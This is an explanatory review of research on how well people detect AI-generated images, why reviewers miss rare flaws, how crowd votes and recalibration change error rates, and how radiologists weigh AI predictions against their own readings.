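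| Viewing time | AI images caught | Photographs wrongly flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 28% | 1.17 | 0 |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 23% | 1.48 | 0 |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 23% | 1.58 | −0.05 |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 23% | 1.65 | −0.09 |

One second of viewing gives people most of their ability to detect AI-made images. The next four seconds raise sensitivity (d') by 0.31, and the fifteen after that raise it by only 0.18. With unlimited time, the catch rate remained at about 82%.

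The plateau for photographs makes sense because a longer look may turn up a flaw in an AI picture, but a photograph seldom contains anything that proves it is real. Longer viewing could also have raised false alarms by leading people to imagine faults in photographs. It didn't, so the extra time mostly improved sensitivity rather than making people more suspicious.

Two people looking for five seconds each might do better than one person looking for twenty. If the two averaged their suspicion ratings and their errors were independent, their combined d' would be 2.09, compared with 1.65 for the one person. By the formula for correlated cues, the pair would stay ahead as long as their errors correlated at less than about 0.6. But some pictures fool almost everyone, which makes errors correlate, so the real advantage could be small.

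Kamali and colleagues found that the share of AI pictures people judged worse than chance fell from 43% at one second to 30% at five, 25% at ten and 17% at twenty, with no further fall when time was unlimited. These figures probably include pictures on which people did about as well as guessing, which is how the paper's discussion describes them. If people had caught 43% of the pictures less than half the time, they would have needed to catch the others about 89% of the time to average 72%, which seems unlikely because the analysis left out the easiest pictures. Still, some pictures did fool most people at a glance. People identified one group scene as AI-made 27% of the time at one second and 70% of the time at twenty.

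### Flaws that people do not notice

Extra time helped most with functional flaws. The team labelled the flaws in 218 AI pictures that people had caught less than 80% of the time. At one second, people caught 55% of pictures with functional flaws, 59% with anatomical flaws and 60% with stylistic ones. Unlimited time raised the rate by 18 points for functional flaws and by 11 points for each of the other two types, which left all three about level. Functional flaws are often outside the main subject, in a buckle or a background table, and the viewer has to know how the object should look.

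Visitors could also explain why they thought a picture was AI-made. About 61% of their comments mentioned anatomy and only 21% mentioned functional flaws, although functional flaws were the most common kind in the labelled pictures. The comparison is loose because a language model sorted the comments, which covered both easy and hard pictures.

More flaws did not always make a picture easier to catch. One picture had a badly formed hand, an oddly shaped table, strange wall panels and a face that was too soft. These were three kinds of flaw, but none stood out, and people caught the picture only 38% of the time. They caught another picture 73% of the time, although its only labelled flaw was an obvious film-like look. In theory, three independent cues help more than one, provided the viewer notices them.

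They may also have been poor cues. Retouched photographs have soft faces too, and the people who labelled the flaws already knew that the pictures were AI-made. But more time would not make a worthless cue useful, so the large gain for functional flaws suggests that failing to notice them is a big part of why people miss AI-made images. The labelled set can't show that the number of flaws is unimportant in general, because it would have excluded any picture whose many flaws made it obvious.

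Eye-tracking gives more direct evidence. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded where 40 people looked during five-second videos, half of them AI-made. In one AI video, an orange ball rolls quickly across the scene while a tennis ball slowly turns from green to brown. People who thought the video was real had looked more at areas away from the tennis ball. This is an illustration from a single video, not a statistical test. Across all the AI videos, people paused their gaze on more points when they wrongly judged a video real, so they seem to have missed the errors despite searching for them.

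In the second experiment of *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), people watched each video twice before judging it. In one video, a dispenser pours juice but the level of the liquid never changes. People watched the moving stream on the first viewing and looked more at the level on the second. Overall, they were right about 78% of the time, compared with 71% for similar physics videos in the first experiment, where people saw each video once. The two experiments used different people and clips, so the second viewing may not explain the whole gain. People's gaze also moved away from the most eye-catching areas on the second viewing of real videos, which suggests they were searching for errors in general rather than reacting to one they had found.

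Telling people what to look for seems to help somewhat. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson on the five kinds of flaw. The analysts judged 40 pictures before the lesson and 40 after, and their d' rose by 0.36. The paper reports a gain of 9 percentage points in accuracy, mostly on real photographs, but this figure appears to come from misreading the regression. Two groups judged the two halves of the picture set in opposite orders, and the 9 points are the difference between the groups' improvements. If the lesson helped both groups equally, that difference only reflects which half was harder. Using the paper's coefficients to compare the same pictures before and after the lesson gives a gain of 5 or 6 points, with roughly 8 on AI pictures and 3 on photographs.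 Practice may account for part of this gain, since there was no untrained group for comparison.

### Scenes, selection and first answers

In the website experiment, Kamali and colleagues conclude that people do better on more complex scenes, but their results only partly support this. Portraits were the hardest, with a d' of 1.16, compared with 1.44 for both full-length pictures of one person and posed groups. Portraits have blurred backgrounds and simple poses, which leave fewer places for errors, and real portraits are often retouched. However, candid groups, the most complex category, had a d' of 1.29, lower than posed groups. A busy scene has more places for errors, but perhaps it also takes longer to search.

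Hand-picking made the AI pictures much harder to catch. The team reran the prompts for 39 of them at least 11 times each and kept every result. Of the 482 reruns, 408 were easier to catch than the hand-picked original from the same prompt. In one case, people caught the original 37% of the time and the reruns between 42% and 83%. A reviewer who sees everything a system produces will therefore come across more obvious failures than one who sees only what somebody chose to submit.

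Visitors called 63% of their first pictures fake, but the tendency to answer "fake" faded after a few more. Kamali and colleagues treat it as a bias, but the site did not balance real and AI pictures for the first three months. If it had shown them in proportion to their numbers, about three AI pictures to one photograph, a person with average accuracy would have called 63% or 64% fake without being unusually suspicious. The mix alone would not explain why the tendency faded. The site gave the right answer after every picture, which may have taught people to be less suspicious. The time limits began after five pictures, so this early bias should have had little effect on the results by viewing time.

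These are favourable conditions for catching fakes. The visitors had come to test themselves, knew what to look for, and saw a fake at least half the time, whereas flaws in a review queue may be rare enough to change how people search. The generators also date from 2024, and some of the flaws in their images have since become less common.

### Other pictures and very different scores

Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed a Microsoft quiz that 12,500 people completed in one week of August 2024. People were right in 62% of about 287,000 judgments. The team did not deliberately choose deceptive pictures, but it included landscapes, which were harder to judge than pictures of people. People were right less than half the time on photographs in which AI had replaced a single object, and on faces that look like amateur snapshots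 but came from an older type of generator.

The three pictures that people misjudged most often were all real. They came from the US national archives and had unusual light or colours. Only 12.6% of answers were right for one showing American troops in Afghanistan. Roca and colleagues suggest that people have learned to associate AI with a polished, studio-like style. That style is easy to notice, but it is a good cue only while it appears in AI images and not in real photographs.

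For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), Pavão hand-picked the most convincing pictures of men and women from a newer version of Midjourney. The 165 participants were right 54% of the time and averaged 7.3 seconds per picture. Pictures from some newer generators are hard to catch even without hand-picking. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef used six generators to imitate photographs that people submit in disputes, such as pictures of damaged goods, and kept one result for each prompt. Their 136 participants caught 93% of the pictures from the easiest generator and 48.5% from the hardest, Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Participants flagged only 36% of real photographs as AI-made, so they could still tell Gemini's pictures from real ones to some degree (d' of about 0.33), although Tan and colleagues call the 48.5% indistinguishable from chance.

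The two studies seem to disagree about whether taking longer helps. Pavão found that slower answers were more accurate, while in Tan and colleagues' data accuracy fell from 72% for the fastest fifth of answers to 61% for the slowest. In both studies, people chose how long to look. They probably spent longer on hard pictures, which would lower the accuracy of slow answers, but careful people may also be slower in general, which would raise it. Tan and colleagues infer that more thought would not help with the pictures people answer slowly, but their data can't show this. Only the website experiment assigned viewing times at random. Most of the gain in that experiment came within about 12 seconds, which is how long even the fastest fifth of answers took in Tan and colleagues' study.

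People did far better in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), by Kim and Kim. The portraits came from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 in July 2025, and 1,664 people judged them with no time limit and were 85% accurate. People on computers scored 3.65 points higher than people on phones. Accuracy also fell faster with age on phones, by 0.61 points a year compared with 0.23 on computers. A small screen may hide weak cues, but people chose their own devices, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, which gives the separate rates in the last row below.

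| Study | Pictures | AI images caught | Photographs wrongly flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamali and colleagues, 20 seconds | People, hand-picked, 2024 | 82% | 23% | 1.65 |
| Roca and colleagues | Mixed subjects, 2024 | 63% | 41% | 0.56 |
| Pavão | People, hand-picked, 2025 | 52% | 44% | 0.19 |
| Tan and colleagues | Evidence photographs, not hand-picked | 65% | 36% | 0.76 |
| Kim and Kim | Portraits, July 2025 | 85% | 14% | 2.09 |

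The highest and lowest d' both come from pictures of people made by 2025 generators, so the choice of pictures evidently matters more than the year.

### People and models on the same portraits

Kim and colleagues gave 198 of those portraits to 19 vision-language models, AI systems that take in pictures as well as text. The best of the 14 models they tested in June 2026 did about as well as people in their twenties and thirties. Two models released in July did better at telling the portraits apart. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a d' of 3.13 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 3.41, while people in their twenties averaged 2.33.

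The models' criteria varied much more than people's. They ranged from −1.10 to 1.45, whereas people's stayed close to neutral in every age group, even though their d' fell with age. Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 AI portraits but also flagged 23% of the real ones, which gave it a criterion of −0.97. Its accuracy was therefore 88.6%, almost the same as for people in their twenties (88.5%). With a neutral criterion, the same d' would give about 96%. Anyone who uses such a model to screen images should first check its criterion on known examples, and keep the prompt fixed. When Kim and colleagues changed the labelled examples in the prompt, the answer changed at least once in six runs for about a quarter of the pictures, although some of this was random variation between runs.

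On the dispute photographs, four earlier models never flagged a real photograph, but they caught only 32% to 58% of the AI-made ones. Tan and colleagues also found that the models tended to make the same errors as each other, and that these errors had little to do with people's. Pairing a model with a human reviewer should therefore help more than pairing it with another model.

A reviewer might also want to read the model's reasons, but they can be misleading. When the models in Kim and colleagues' study cited over-smooth skin, their accuracy was 24 points above average on AI portraits and 78 points below average on real ones. They mostly mentioned smooth skin when they had answered "AI", whether or not that was right. The reason may follow from the verdict rather than lead to it, as it may have for the people who ticked cues after watching deepfakes. It was still somewhat informative, because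 "AI" verdicts that cited smooth skin were right 12 points more often than those that did not.

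## Finding rare abnormal cells, alone and in crowds

Flaws in a review queue are usually much rarer than the fakes in the image experiments. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for target objects in cluttered pictures, somewhat like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did, as Fleck and Mitroff report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*.

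The effect was hard to remove. In 2007 Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task, such as having two people search together or forcing slower answers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only change that helped people find rare targets was inserting bursts of trials with common targets and feedback on whether their answers were correct. The bursts also increased false alarms.

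Rarity affects experts too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a hospital's breast screening service. They did this over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers and wrongly flagged 20% of the planted healthy cases. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory sitting, they missed 12% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 27% of the healthy cases. These rates give a criterion (c) of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory. Sensitivity (d') was lower in the clinic, at 1.37 compared with 1.79, but with so few cases that could be chance. The radiologists also knew in the laboratory that they were in a study, so rarity wasn't the only difference. But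 many of the missed cancers were visible, since all six readers found 7 of the 15 that had been missed in the clinic.

### What rarity changes

When targets are rare, people might demand more evidence before reporting one, give up the search sooner, or see targets less well. Fleck and Mitroff suspected a simpler cause, that people who keep pressing "no" press it again before they can stop themselves. They asked 20 people to look for tools among other objects, and let half of them press a key to correct their previous answer. Without this option, misses rose from 10% when half the pictures contained a tool to 31% when 2% did. With it, misses rose from 4% to 10%, an increase that was not statistically significant in a group of ten.

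But that group's false alarms also fell from 0.8% to 0.03%, so its criterion probably still rose. Slips of the finger are less likely when a person spends a minute on each item. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that such slips explain misses in radiology, where reading a scan takes 30 to 90 seconds.

General haste doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* quotes a later study by Wolfe's group in which 98% of simulated bags contained a target. People raised more false alarms, as they would with a lower criterion for answering "yes", but they didn't give that answer any faster, even though they gave it very often.

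*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) gives the best summary of the evidence, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity raised the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations and had no reliable effect on d'. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. Both measures describe people's answers rather than how they search, so someone who stops looking too early can appear to have a strict criterion.

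The shift was larger in studies that told people after every answer whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues think that repeatedly being told nothing was there teaches people to expect nothing. Reviewers of AI outputs seldom get such feedback, so the shift might be smaller for them.

Mind wandering may also lead people to miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for a letter T that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the displays, they said whether they had been thinking about the search. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when targets were rare. But mind wandering wasn't randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the misses, and some people may have reported it because they sensed they had answered badly.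 People were also slower to answer "no" when their minds wandered but faster when targets were rare, so mind wandering can't explain all the effects of rarity.

### When the majority misses more

Having several people vote, a natural safeguard against mistakes, can increase the share of rare abnormal cells that they miss. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students judged whether white blood cells were cancerous. The students practised with feedback and then worked without it, but they knew what share of the cells was abnormal. When that share was 10%, individuals missed 51.1% of the abnormal cells, and majority votes of seven people missed even more. So withholding feedback doesn't stop people from missing flaws they have been told are rare, and this may also apply to a reviewer who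 is told that a system is 98% accurate.

To see why voting failed, suppose each person catches an abnormal cell with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of three catches it if all three flag it, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The majority does worse than one person when

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) < p

Dividing by p and rearranging gives (1 − 2p)(1 − p) > 0. Since 1 − p is positive, p must be below 0.5. Voting amplifies whatever most people tend to do, which here is to miss the cell.

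With misses at 51.1%, p is 0.489, so majority voting would raise misses only slightly, to 51.7% with three voters and 52.4% with seven. The effect on particular cells can be larger. A majority of seven catches a cell 97% of the time if 80% of people catch it, but 13% of the time if only 30% do.

Epping and colleagues attribute the failure to correlated errors, but the derivation assumes independent votes, so a shared reluctance to flag is enough to cause it. The crowd missed more abnormal cells than individuals did, but it raised fewer false alarms. If each student wrongly flagged 5% of normal cells, a majority of seven independent voters would wrongly flag just 0.02%. The crowd would then be much better than one person at telling the cells apart, but its threshold for flagging would be far too high. Flagging a cell whenever at least two of the seven flag it would catch 93% of abnormal cells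 and wrongly flag about 4% of normal ones. Real votes are not fully independent, so the gain would be smaller, but when flaws are rare and misses are serious, a simple majority is probably the wrong rule.

### Changing the feedback

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants labelled the same kind of cells. Two thirds of the images were the real work. Participants got no feedback on these, and 20% showed abnormal cells. For the other third, participants saw the correct answer after responding. In half of the groups, 20% of these feedback images were abnormal, and in the other half 50% were. Some participants answered yes or no, while others used a slider to state the probability that the cell was abnormal.

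When 20% of the feedback images showed abnormal cells, individuals missed 35–40% of the abnormal cells in the real work and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the normal ones. When 50% did, they missed fewer and wrongly flagged more, which brought the two error rates much closer together. Crowds of nine changed in the same way. The share of abnormal cells in the real work had not changed, so changing the feedback images was enough to shift people's criterion for calling a cell abnormal.

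People may have come to expect more abnormal cells, since they now saw about 30% overall instead of 20%. They may also have been responding to the prizes, which depended only on the feedback images. When 20% of those images are abnormal, a fairly strict criterion for calling a cell abnormal gives the most correct answers, so participants in that group were partly doing what the contest rewarded. A company that pays reviewers for accuracy on a realistic mix of outputs may likewise be encouraging them to miss flaws.

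### Recalibrating people and crowds

Stated probabilities contain more information than votes. In the group with 20% feedback, averaging nine people's probabilities led to far fewer misses than counting nine yes-or-no answers. This supports AISI's idea of taking raters' confidence into account. Probabilities can also be corrected. Epping and colleagues used the images with known answers to fit a formula that is linear in log odds:

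ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

Here p is the stated probability and f(p) is the corrected one. An α above 1 pushes probabilities away from 50%, and a positive β raises them all. For example, if α and β were both 3, 35% would become 76% and 10% would become 3%.

They first fitted the formula separately for each person, then averaged nine people's corrected probabilities and fitted it again to the averages. A probability above 50% counted as a flag. The table shows the results for the groups with 20% feedback.

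| Who labels the cell | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, recalibrated | about 58% | about 3% |
| Nine people, majority vote | 28% | below 3% |
| Nine people, each recalibrated, then averaged | about 55% | below 3% |
| The same, with the average recalibrated too | about 9% | about 3% |

Recalibrating individuals increased their misses because they had been flagging cells too freely given such weak evidence. If only one cell in five is abnormal, an unsure person should usually give an estimate below 50%, which counts as calling the cell normal. The correction raised c from about 0.4 to 1.0, close to the value that minimises total errors at this prevalence (0.8 to 0.9), and hardly changed d'. Epping and colleagues call this overcorrection. Noise probably contributed, since someone who did the minimum of 200 images saw only about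 13 abnormal cells with known answers. But even a perfect correction would have produced many misses with the cutoff still at 50%.

Averaging then creates a new error by understating the combined evidence. Suppose two well-calibrated people with independent evidence each estimate a 40% chance that a cell is abnormal. Abnormal cells make up 20%, so the starting odds are 1 to 4, and each person's evidence multiplies them by 2.67. Together they raise the odds to 1.78 to 1, a probability of 64%. The average is still 40%, so the crowd misses a cell that is probably abnormal based on the two people's combined evidence. The same pattern appears in the data, where about three quarters of cells with a crowd average between 29% and 43% were abnormal.

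Recalibrating the crowd corrects this. It changes the probabilities but not the order in which the crowd ranks cells by suspicion. With α and β both 3, it would flag exactly the cells whose average was above 27%. A manager who only needs a yes or no could therefore get the same result by lowering the cutoff to that level, while someone who needs well-calibrated probabilities would need the formula. Epping and colleagues tried the crowd correction only after correcting individuals, so their results can't show whether the individual correction was necessary.

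After both corrections, nine people together had a d' of about 3.2, compared with about 1.5 for one person. The formula for correlated cues gives roughly that value for nine people whose errors correlate at 0.1. This rough estimate suggests that the participants mostly shared a reluctance to flag cells, which a correction can remove, rather than an inability to detect the same ones, which would remain after correction.

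The biases partly carried over to models trained on the labels. Image classifiers trained on the majority labels from the 20% group missed 24% of abnormal cells, and those trained on the recalibrated crowd labels missed the fewest.

### Planting known targets

If people miss flaws because flaws are rare, a manager can plant more. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, where students looked for a T among Ls. When 50 extra displays, each with a T and feedback, were mixed in with 250 ordinary ones, students caught more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed around 2% or lower. They infer that planting made students better at telling whether a T was present, rather than more willing to report one, but when false alarms are this rare, a change in their rate is hard to detect.

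In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was of one kind, they caught more of that kind but no more of the other. Eye-tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target planted most often, which may explain the result. The planted targets helped even without feedback, but only for the kind that appeared often. Planting only invented citations in AI-written reports might therefore teach reviewers to check citations without helping them notice a missing caveat.

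Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of weapons and bombs into pictures of real bags and alerts screeners straight away when they have found one. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these planted threats, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 2.9% of bags had one. Screeners' catch rates on the planted threats predicted how they did in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

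Such measurement takes many items: Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted threats per screener give a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the individual. By the formula they use, 0.9 would take about 390 threats. If a reviewer checked 50 AI outputs a day and 2.9% contained planted flaws, it would take about 14 weeks to reach 100 planted flaws and about a year to reach 390. The airport system also records only hits and misses, so it can't separate a screener's d' from the criterion.

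Planted threats can also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them and judged that 34% had a visible artifact or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray and 8% for those in bags. Screeners might learn to spot the projection instead of the weapon, which would raise their scores without improving safety. Planted errors in AI text carry the same risk if, for example, a wrong figure contradicts the rest of the document in a way the system's own mistakes seldom do.

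Planting test cases may not be the best use of effort either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. But double screening takes twice the labour, and Becker and colleagues note that experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it reduces the prevalence effect.

### From cells to AI outputs

None of these people were reviewing AI outputs. The reluctance to flag rare targets probably applies there too, because it appears with letters, luggage, cells and mammograms, and among professionals as well as students. The arithmetic of voting certainly applies, since it doesn't depend on what people are judging. Recalibration is harder to transfer because it requires several people to state probabilities for the same item, and a set of items with known answers that resemble the real work. A company collecting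 labels to train a model can arrange this, but it isn't possible for a lawyer approving one contract summary.

AI outputs can also be wrong in many more ways than a cell can be abnormal, and each kind of flaw is rarer than flaws as a whole. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to see. Still, a reviewer who catches common mistakes well could be poor at catching one that appears once in a thousand outputs, and a new version of the AI may introduce kinds of flaw that nobody has thought to plant.

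AI tools can do some of the checking. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the gain came from combining systems that miss different errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Litvak used a language model to judge which comments matched a planted error, and checked only some of the results.

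Litvak did not measure false alarms and counted an error as caught if any system mentioned it. Like flagging a contract summary whenever any cue looks bad, this rule reduces misses but adds false alarms. The eleven systems in Litvak's ranking made about 3,640 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper before removing duplicates. An editor would have to check these to find the nine or so that matter, plus any real errors already in the paper.

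## Radiologists weighing their own reading against an AI's

When an AI tool does part of the checking, the reviewer has to combine its verdict with what they see themselves. Radiology is a good field for studying this because the radiologist and the AI examine the same image, and researchers can compare both readings with the judgment of specialists.

### Chest X-rays with and without AI predictions

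In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients. In some conditions, the radiologists also saw an AI's estimated probability of each abnormality, the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both. The AI used only the image. For each possible abnormality, the radiologists moved a slider to show how likely it was and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up.

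The experiment had three versions. In the first, each radiologist read different patients' X-rays in each of the four conditions. In the second, each read the same 60 patients' X-rays in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In the third, each read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then again with it. The last two versions show how the AI changed a radiologist's reading of the same X-ray.

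Most chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so the team used the average opinion of five chest specialists as the standard. The main analysis covers two broad categories, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart. The specialists judged these present in about 15% of cases.

By this standard, the AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at telling abnormal cases from normal ones. Its area under the curve was 0.85, or a d' of about 1.47 if the two bell curves have equal widths. The best statistical combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' readings reached 0.88, or a d' of about 1.66, so the radiologists' readings added useful information. But when the team instead used the average reading of the other participants as the standard, the AI beat only 43% of radiologists.

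Without the AI or the history, radiologists' probabilities were on average 0.226 away from the right answer (0 for absent, 1 for present). The history reduced this error by 0.009, or 4%. The AI increased it by 0.003, well within the margin of error, although radiologists moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The benefit of the history is uncertain, because it almost disappeared when the team corrected the radiologists' probabilities for over- and underconfidence.

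The AI's average effect was near zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Seeing the AI's predicted probability made radiologists more accurate when it was below 20%, but less accurate when it was uncertain, roughly between 20% and 60%. Too few cases were above 80% to say much about confident positive predictions.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that the AI helped radiologists who had been unsure without it and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. The apparent harm may partly be regression to the mean. Someone who gives an unusually low probability on one reading will probably give a higher one on the next, with or without an AI. Comparing results by the AI's confidence avoids this problem because the AI's prediction for an X-ray is always the same.

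### How an ideal reader would combine the two

Agarwal and colleagues compare the radiologists with an ideal reader who follows Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. If a radiologist thinks an abnormality is 20% likely, the odds are 1 to 4. The ideal reader multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the AI's prediction would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent, among cases that look like this one to the radiologist. If the prediction would be 6 times more likely, the odds become 6 to 4, a probability of 60%.

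In logarithms the multiplication becomes an addition, and each part can have a weight:

log(odds with AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from own reading)

Here d is a weight and is unrelated to d'. For the ideal reader, b and d are both 1. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight relative to their own reading.

To estimate the weights, the team took each radiologist's own odds from the reading without AI. They then trained a statistical model to predict the specialists' verdict from the radiologist's and the AI's probabilities together. The gap between this prediction and the radiologist's own reading is what the AI should have added. They then looked for the b and d that best explained where radiologists put the slider when they could see the AI's prediction. They used other radiologists' readings of the same X-ray to correct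 for the noise in a single reading.

In the best-fitting version of the model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. A prediction that should multiply the odds by 6 therefore multiplied them by only about 1.6, and the radiologist in the example would end up at 32% instead of 60%.

Giving the AI too little weight can't explain why its uncertain predictions did harm. A reader who makes only this mistake adjusts their judgment in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever the AI changes that reader's decision, an ideal reader would have made the same change.

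### Counting the same evidence twice

Radiologists' second departure from the ideal was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Suppose 10% of patients have a cloudy lung, odds of 1 to 9, and the X-ray shows a faint shadow that is six times as common in patients with the condition. The radiologist notices the shadow and arrives at odds of 6 to 9, or 40%. The AI's prediction is also 40%, based entirely on the same shadow, so it adds no new information and the right answer is still 40%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as new evidence multiplies the odds by 6 again and gets 36 to 9, or 80%.

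With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist would put the probability of the condition at 53%. The low weight on the AI reduces the error from double counting, but the radiologist now thinks the condition is more likely than not. The same problem arises with the correlated cues in the contract summary, where a second cue adds less information than it seems to.

Double counting can even move a reader's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI gives the same patient a probability of 20%, which is above the 10% average. A radiologist who treats this as independent evidence raises their estimate from 40% to 60%. But if the AI's lower figure reflects the same shadow, it is probably a reason to lower the estimate. In the experiment, radiologists similarly raised their estimates on average when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, while the ideal reader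 would have lowered them.

The model with double counting fitted the data much better than the two alternatives that allowed for the overlap between the radiologists' information and the AI's. In 22.5% of cases, ignoring this overlap should have moved radiologists' assessments in the wrong direction. Their error in these cases rose by 0.042 with the AI, whereas the ideal reader's would have fallen by 0.085. The grouping uses the radiologists' own unaided readings, so regression to the mean may account for some of the rise.

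Radiologists may also have made errors because the AI's predictions seem to have been too high. The predictions averaged about 31% in the first version of the experiment, roughly twice the share of cases in which the specialists found an abnormality. Radiologists who took them at face value would have raised their estimates too often even without double counting the evidence they shared with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood the predictions. The two problems would need different remedies, and a hospital can recalibrate an AI's probabilities more easily than it can teach people to allow for shared evidence.

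Given how radiologists actually used the AI, the team calculates that most cases are best assigned to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone. For cloudy lungs, radiologists would be involved in 51% of cases if missing an abnormality were very harmful, and would read most of those without the AI. One of the team, Pranav Rajpurkar, also argued for separate roles in an editorial with the cardiologist Eric Topol. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) quotes him as saying that "we're stuck between distrust and dependence". But this division of labour is best only for radiologists who make these mistakes in combining the evidence. If they combined it correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction.

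Some radiologists may already weigh AI advice better than others. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) analysed 15 kinds of finding from the same experiment and calculated that accuracy rose from 90.1% without AI to 90.6% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more. Among equally accurate ones, those whose confidence matched their accuracy gained more, perhaps because they knew better when to defer to the AI. This link is tentative, because it was not significant (p = 0.24) with another common measure of calibration. Accuracy is also a poor measure here. By a rough calculation from the published figures, only about 6% of the possible findings were present, so a reader who marked everything absent would have been right about 94% of the time. Some radiologists may therefore have become more accurate simply by flagging fewer findings.

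### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) found much heavier reliance on AI. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had made up but presented as an AI's. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

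The first two columns of figures below show the results by level of experience, as given in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. We calculated the last two columns. For d', a catch means correcting a wrong suggestion, and a false alarm means changing a correct one.

| Readers | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Right overall | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 0.0 |
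| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 0.8 |

Inexperienced readers accepted too many wrong suggestions and rejected too many correct ones, changing correct suggestions about as often as they corrected wrong ones. The suggestions were right 70% of the time, so these readers would have scored higher by copying every one. The true d' values may be somewhat higher, since a reader who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong category doesn't count as having caught it.

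The experiment can't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did compared with no suggestion, because every mammogram came with an AI suggestion. A 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, included readings without AI. The share of inexperienced readers' ratings that called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% without AI to 23% when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). For moderately experienced readers it fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 ratings, but as with the mammograms, experience protected readers at least partly.

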